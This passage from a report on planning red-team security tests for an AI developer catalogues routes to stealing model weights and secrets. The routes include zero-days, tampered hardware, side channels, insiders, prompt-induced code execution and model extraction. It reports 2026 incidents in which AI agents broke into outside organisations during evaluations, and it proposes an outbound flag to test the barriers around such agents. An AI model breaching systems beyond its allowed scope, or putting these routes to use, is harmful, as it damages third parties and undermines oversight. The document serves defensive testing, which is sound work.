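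| **Total (38)** | **15** | **14** | **9** |

These are the routes to algorithmic secrets:

| Category | Try | Grant | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws that have a patch; known flaws without a full patch | A single unknown flaw | – |
| Abusing logins | Deceiving staff; finding exposed passwords; widening access already gained | – | – |
| Undermining access control | Getting past authentication | Stolen secrets behind a security protocol | – |
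| Going round access control | Wrong settings; less secure copies | – | – |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software; prompts that make a model run code; leaks through coding assistants | – | Working out a model from its answers; poisoned data that makes a model leak secrets |
| Human intelligence | – | Bribery; extortion; seduction; planted job candidates | Pressure on the company; former employees; elicitation |
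| Unusual access to data or networks | Surveillance from outside; reflected light or sound; network equipment; other devices | Isolated networks | Surveillance from inside; surveillance through other devices; side channels; wiretaps |
| Physical access | Entering the site; planting devices; removing devices; beating locks and cameras; looking over shoulders | Devices in other places | Breaking open secure hardware; armed break-in; military takeover |
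| Supply chain | – | Suppliers' services and equipment; vendors with access to data; front companies; outside code | – |
| **Total (44)** | **20** | **12** | **12** |

Testers can therefore attempt 39% of the routes to weights and 45% of the routes to secrets. But they can attempt none of the seven routes in human intelligence, the category that most worried the experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, so the higher percentage for secrets doesn't mean that secrets are easier to test.

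Several placements are close calls, and someone else could easily place five or six routes differently. Wiretaps are under "grant" for weights because the control team can give the testers some recorded traffic and see whether they can decrypt it. A recording of two researchers talking would be the secret itself, so wiretaps are out of reach for secrets. Testers can try surveillance from outside only if the control team stages a conversation for them.

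Some gaps matter only to developers that need to withstand stronger attackers. RAND judged that eight of the 38 routes to model weights were probably infeasible for attackers below OC4, so a developer that only needs to withstand criminals can ignore those eight.

### Unknown flaws

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about, so no patch exists. RAND gives market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million, and cites an earlier study in which others typically took five years to discover a flaw that an attacker had found. Testers might find a zero-day in twelve weeks, but the developer can't count on it. The control team can let the testers run their own program on one server, as if they had used a zero-day to get there.

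States may hold many zero-days at once. Chinese law requires people who find a zero-day to tell the government before they tell the vendor, so RAND expects the government to have most zero-days reported from China before anyone fixes them. An attacker with fifty zero-days is much harder to defend against than an attacker with two, because the former can also disable the monitoring software and whatever stands behind it. If the control team granted the testers fifty footholds, few defences would be left to test.

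Testing the defences one at a time is a partial remedy. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if every other layer has failed. Reviewers test each layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. A developer with four layers could start its testers just outside each one in turn, with three weeks for each. It would learn whether each layer works alone, but not whether an attacker could get through all four undetected.

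### Tampered hardware and side channels

Anyone can buy, for $180, a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Testers can leave a harmless version in an office and see whether anyone finds it. RAND recommends searching for unauthorised devices routinely, perhaps monthly, from SL3 upwards.

Testers can't do the same for a processor that someone altered before delivery. They would attack the machine in the usual way and probably get the same result whether or not it contained the altered part. "Suppliers' services and equipment" is under "grant" because many known cases involve software or a supplier's access, but hardware altered before delivery is out of reach.

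Finding an altered processor requires an inspection. At SL4, RAND wants developers to have the source code of all their hardware audited, and it describes network cards and graphics processors as a particularly large gap. This gap matters for AI developers because their clusters consist mostly of graphics processors connected by network cards.

Inspecting a small sample of machines will probably miss tampering that affects only a few of them. Suppose an attacker has altered ten machines in a cluster of 10,000. If engineers take apart 100 machines chosen at random, they have about a 10% chance of finding an altered one. For a 95% chance, they would have to take apart about 2,600. These chances are lower if the engineers might not recognise an alteration when they see it. Checking a delivery before installation is cheaper than dismantling a working cluster, so this is a job for the purchasing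 department well before any test.

*Side channels* are signals that a machine gives off as it works, such as sound, heat, radio waves and changes in power use. Many experts think they are too slow to leak a whole set of weights, but a decryption key is short. RAND cites researchers who extracted keys from outside a room with equipment that cost $3,000. The control team could give the testers a key, but the testers would then have the key flag without having extracted it, and the developer still wouldn't know whether its machines leak.

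The developer would do better to have specialists measure side-channel leakage from a spare machine in a laboratory and check where the real machines are kept. RAND advises against keeping them near windows or thin walls shared with strangers. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about side channels, so it is hard to say how much a developer should spend on defending against them.

### Physical entry

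According to data that RAND cites, almost 12% of more than 20,000 publicly reported American data breaches had a physical element, though this may include incidents as ordinary as a lost laptop. Testers can try to talk their way into the developer's own offices. Thieves posing as overnight cleaners once installed keystroke recorders at a Japanese bank in London, and a tester could attempt the same with a device that records nothing.

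If the cloud company lets testers try to enter a rented data centre, its guards need a quick way to check whether anyone they catch is a tester.

Testers should not simulate violence, although real attackers do use it. Robbers broke into a data facility in Chicago and incapacitated the guard, in the fourth break-in there in two years. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. A developer can't test such events, but it can prepare for them by discussing them with its guards and engineers.

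### Patient insiders and intruders already inside

Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the American intelligence community for well over a decade. Testers with an employee's permissions can show what someone in her position could take, but they can't easily imitate spying over such a long period. A spy who takes one document a month would take about three during the attack phase, and monitoring software might never detect the thefts.

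The control team could partly fix this by starting early. One of its members could use a normal work account to copy one planted document a month during the test's fifteen months. If nobody noticed, the developer would have some evidence about slow theft that the testers couldn't provide.

Testing with a borrowed account also leaves out the behaviour that might give a real insider away. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of stealing data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. A tester logged in as an engineer shows no warning signs such as sudden debts or a grudge against a manager, so the test can't measure whether colleagues would notice them.

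Coercion is even harder to imitate, because spies can threaten a researcher's family and no lawful test could do anything similar. The developer can at least check that staff know whom to call. At SL4, RAND recommends giving them a contact outside the company as well, such as the FBI, in case a senior person is involved. An outside contact would also help if an executive were secretly cooperating with a spy, because that executive might be the one who approves the scope.

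Finally, an attacker may already be inside the developer's network, and testers might never find them because they are looking for a route to their flags. According to RAND, most intrusions by state-level attackers go undiscovered for years. In comments published by the Bank of England, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a group that has targeted American infrastructure. The group uses valid logins and tools already on the victim's network, so much of its activity can look like normal work.

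The developer should therefore search for intruders before the test starts. It can compare its security software with a clean reference copy and have specialists look for activity that automated alerts have missed. Searching first also keeps an existing intruder from learning from watching the testers. If the testers later find traces that aren't their own, they should stop and tell the control team.

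### Copying a model through its public interface

Adversarial distillation, which Meserole warned Congress about in 2026, copies a model using its answers and needs no intrusion. RAND distinguishes it from *model extraction*, in which someone tries to calculate the model's weights from its answers. Researchers have used extraction to recover one component of several OpenAI models with ordinary customer access. Experts' opinions on how hard extraction is ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

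Testers can't settle that disagreement, but they can measure how many answers a copier could collect. Suppose Northmere limits each account to 100 tokens per second, RAND's example figure. One account running nonstop for twelve weeks could collect about 726 million tokens, and fifty accounts about 36 billion. A copier has good reason to spread the work across many fake customers, so RAND recommends looking for unusual behaviour across all users as well as within each account.

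The testers could open fifty accounts under different names and record how many answers they had collected from the model by the time someone noticed. Northmere would learn whether its monitoring works. Its researchers could also train a small model on those answers to estimate roughly how good a copy they would produce, but that would be a separate research project, and a rival with more computers might make a much better copy.

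An intruder can also make copying easier. RAND points out that someone with an employee's login might reset the counters that limit a customer's usage. The testers could easily attempt this. The control team could set a low limit on a dummy account and count a flag as reached if the testers raised that limit.

### Attacks that start inside and go out

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, models that can take actions on computers, had reached outside systems during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

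All twelve of Northmere's flags are inside the company, and all three of its scenarios involve people trying to reach them. The testers could fail to reach any flag even while one of Northmere's AI agents was breaking into another organization's network. The transfer flag comes closest to covering this, but it only covers moving a large file out of the company, and an agent can do a lot of harm without taking the model weights.

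A developer could add an *outbound flag*. The testers would start with the permissions an agent has in the environment where the company evaluates its models, and would have to get an agreed message to an outside server. The control team must own that server, because reaching anyone else's would repeat the accident.

RAND recommends a similar check at SL4, with software inside the protected network repeatedly trying to contact the internet. Many classified government networks run such checks. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred on these networks about 300 times a year, which would be about 69 times in twelve weeks. A network documented as isolated may therefore have unintended gaps.

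The outbound flag tests the barriers around an agent but not the agent itself. A human tester can't show whether a model would look for a way out, or how quickly a large group of agents would find one. Developers need to evaluate the model's behaviour to learn that. The incidents in 2026 happened during evaluations, so developers' evaluation environments are a sensible first place for the flag.

### Two rules that make room for these gaps

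The European Commission's regulation offers two ways to deal with threats that the ordinary scenarios leave out. Article 10(4) allows a scenario-X, and Article 12(5) allows the joint purple-teaming exercise after the attack to cover issues that the testers couldn't test during it.

Northmere could use scenario-X for an agent that goes out of control, most simply by rewriting scenario C to replace the disloyal engineer with an AI agent that has the same permissions. The testers would still try to swap a checkpoint and release an unapproved model, and would also attempt the outbound flag. Northmere would lose some evidence about how people react to a colleague who behaves suspiciously, since an agent doesn't talk to staff in person or ask them for favours.

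After the events of 2026, an intelligence provider could reasonably argue that this is a current threat and doesn't need the scenario-X slot. Northmere could then use that slot for an attacker with several zero-days. The testers would be given a new foothold each time a defence stopped them, and the log would record which defences detected them.

The joint exercise suits attacks that nobody can safely imitate. For an armed break-in, the control team could ask the guards and engineers to explain, minute by minute, how they would cut off the machines and destroy the keys. They might discover that nobody could destroy the keys if one particular person were away. For side channels, the two sides could review the floor plan together. Because everyone knows what is happening, the exercise can reveal flaws in a plan but can't show that tired staff would follow it at three in the morning.

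Some gaps fit neither rule. Better purchasing checks would do more to guard against altered processors than any test scenario, and a joint exercise won't identify a spy among the participants.

### What a captured or missed flag proves

A captured flag proves that one route worked, at one time, with whatever help the testers received. If they were given a login, the flag doesn't show how hard that login would have been to steal. Nor does it show how many other routes lead to the same asset, so closing the one they used may not protect it.

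A missed flag is harder to interpret. Suppose Northmere's managers think there is an even chance that the defences around the weights are weak. Suppose also that the testers would capture the storage flag 70% of the time if the defences were weak and 10% of the time if they were strong. If they miss it, the chance that the defences are weak falls to

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25.

The managers have learned something, but there is still a one-in-four chance that the defences are weak. For a route that the testers can't try, the result would be the same whether the defences were weak or strong, so the chance that they are weak stays at 50%.

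Real attackers may also try more than once. If each operation has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeds is 65%. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 operations a year at the OC4 level, though not all against the same company.

A missed flag is good evidence about the defenders if they spotted the testers and locked them out, but much weaker evidence if the testers ran out of time or the control team forbade the last step. The log should record which of these happened for each missed flag. A different team might have reached the flag, and the Bank of England encourages firms to change providers between tests because a new team brings different methods.

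### What thirteen British tests found

The Bank of England's review of CBEST tests in 2025, for example, covers thirteen assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and other financial firms. Testers most often imitated highly capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders, and the most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, social engineering or an insider.

The weaknesses the testers exploited were mostly ordinary. Some firms had unpatched systems, or gave administrators more access than they needed. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares. Help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Some firms had poorly tuned alerts or didn't notice data leaving, and others didn't separate their development systems from the ones that served customers.

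An AI developer could have any of these problems, and some would be serious. A password in a spreadsheet might give access to the store that holds the developer's model weights. Weak separation between development and live systems would let an attacker who had broken into a researcher's unfinished project reach the machines that serve customers.

The testers succeeded with 469 tactics, an average of 36 per test, but the Bank of England doesn't report how many tactics failed or how many flags the testers reached. A tactic can be a small step, such as collecting employees' names, so a firm could suffer dozens of them and still keep the testers away from its payment systems. The review also combines the findings, so readers can't tell whether two firms had most of the problems or all thirteen had a few.

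Nearly all the weaknesses the review describes are in the "try" column of the tables above. This may be because attackers rarely need anything more exotic, or because testers with a deadline take the easiest way in and learn little about the defences they never had to face. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but the review can't show how much each contributes. It also isn't evidence that the firms were safe from altered chips or patient spies.

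The Bank of England could make future reviews more informative by publishing totals across all firms for the flags testers attempted, the flags they reached without a leg-up, and the flags they missed because defenders stopped them. With thirteen firms, these totals probably wouldn't expose any one firm. An authority that tested only three or four AI developers would find it much harder to publish the same figures without exposing one of them.
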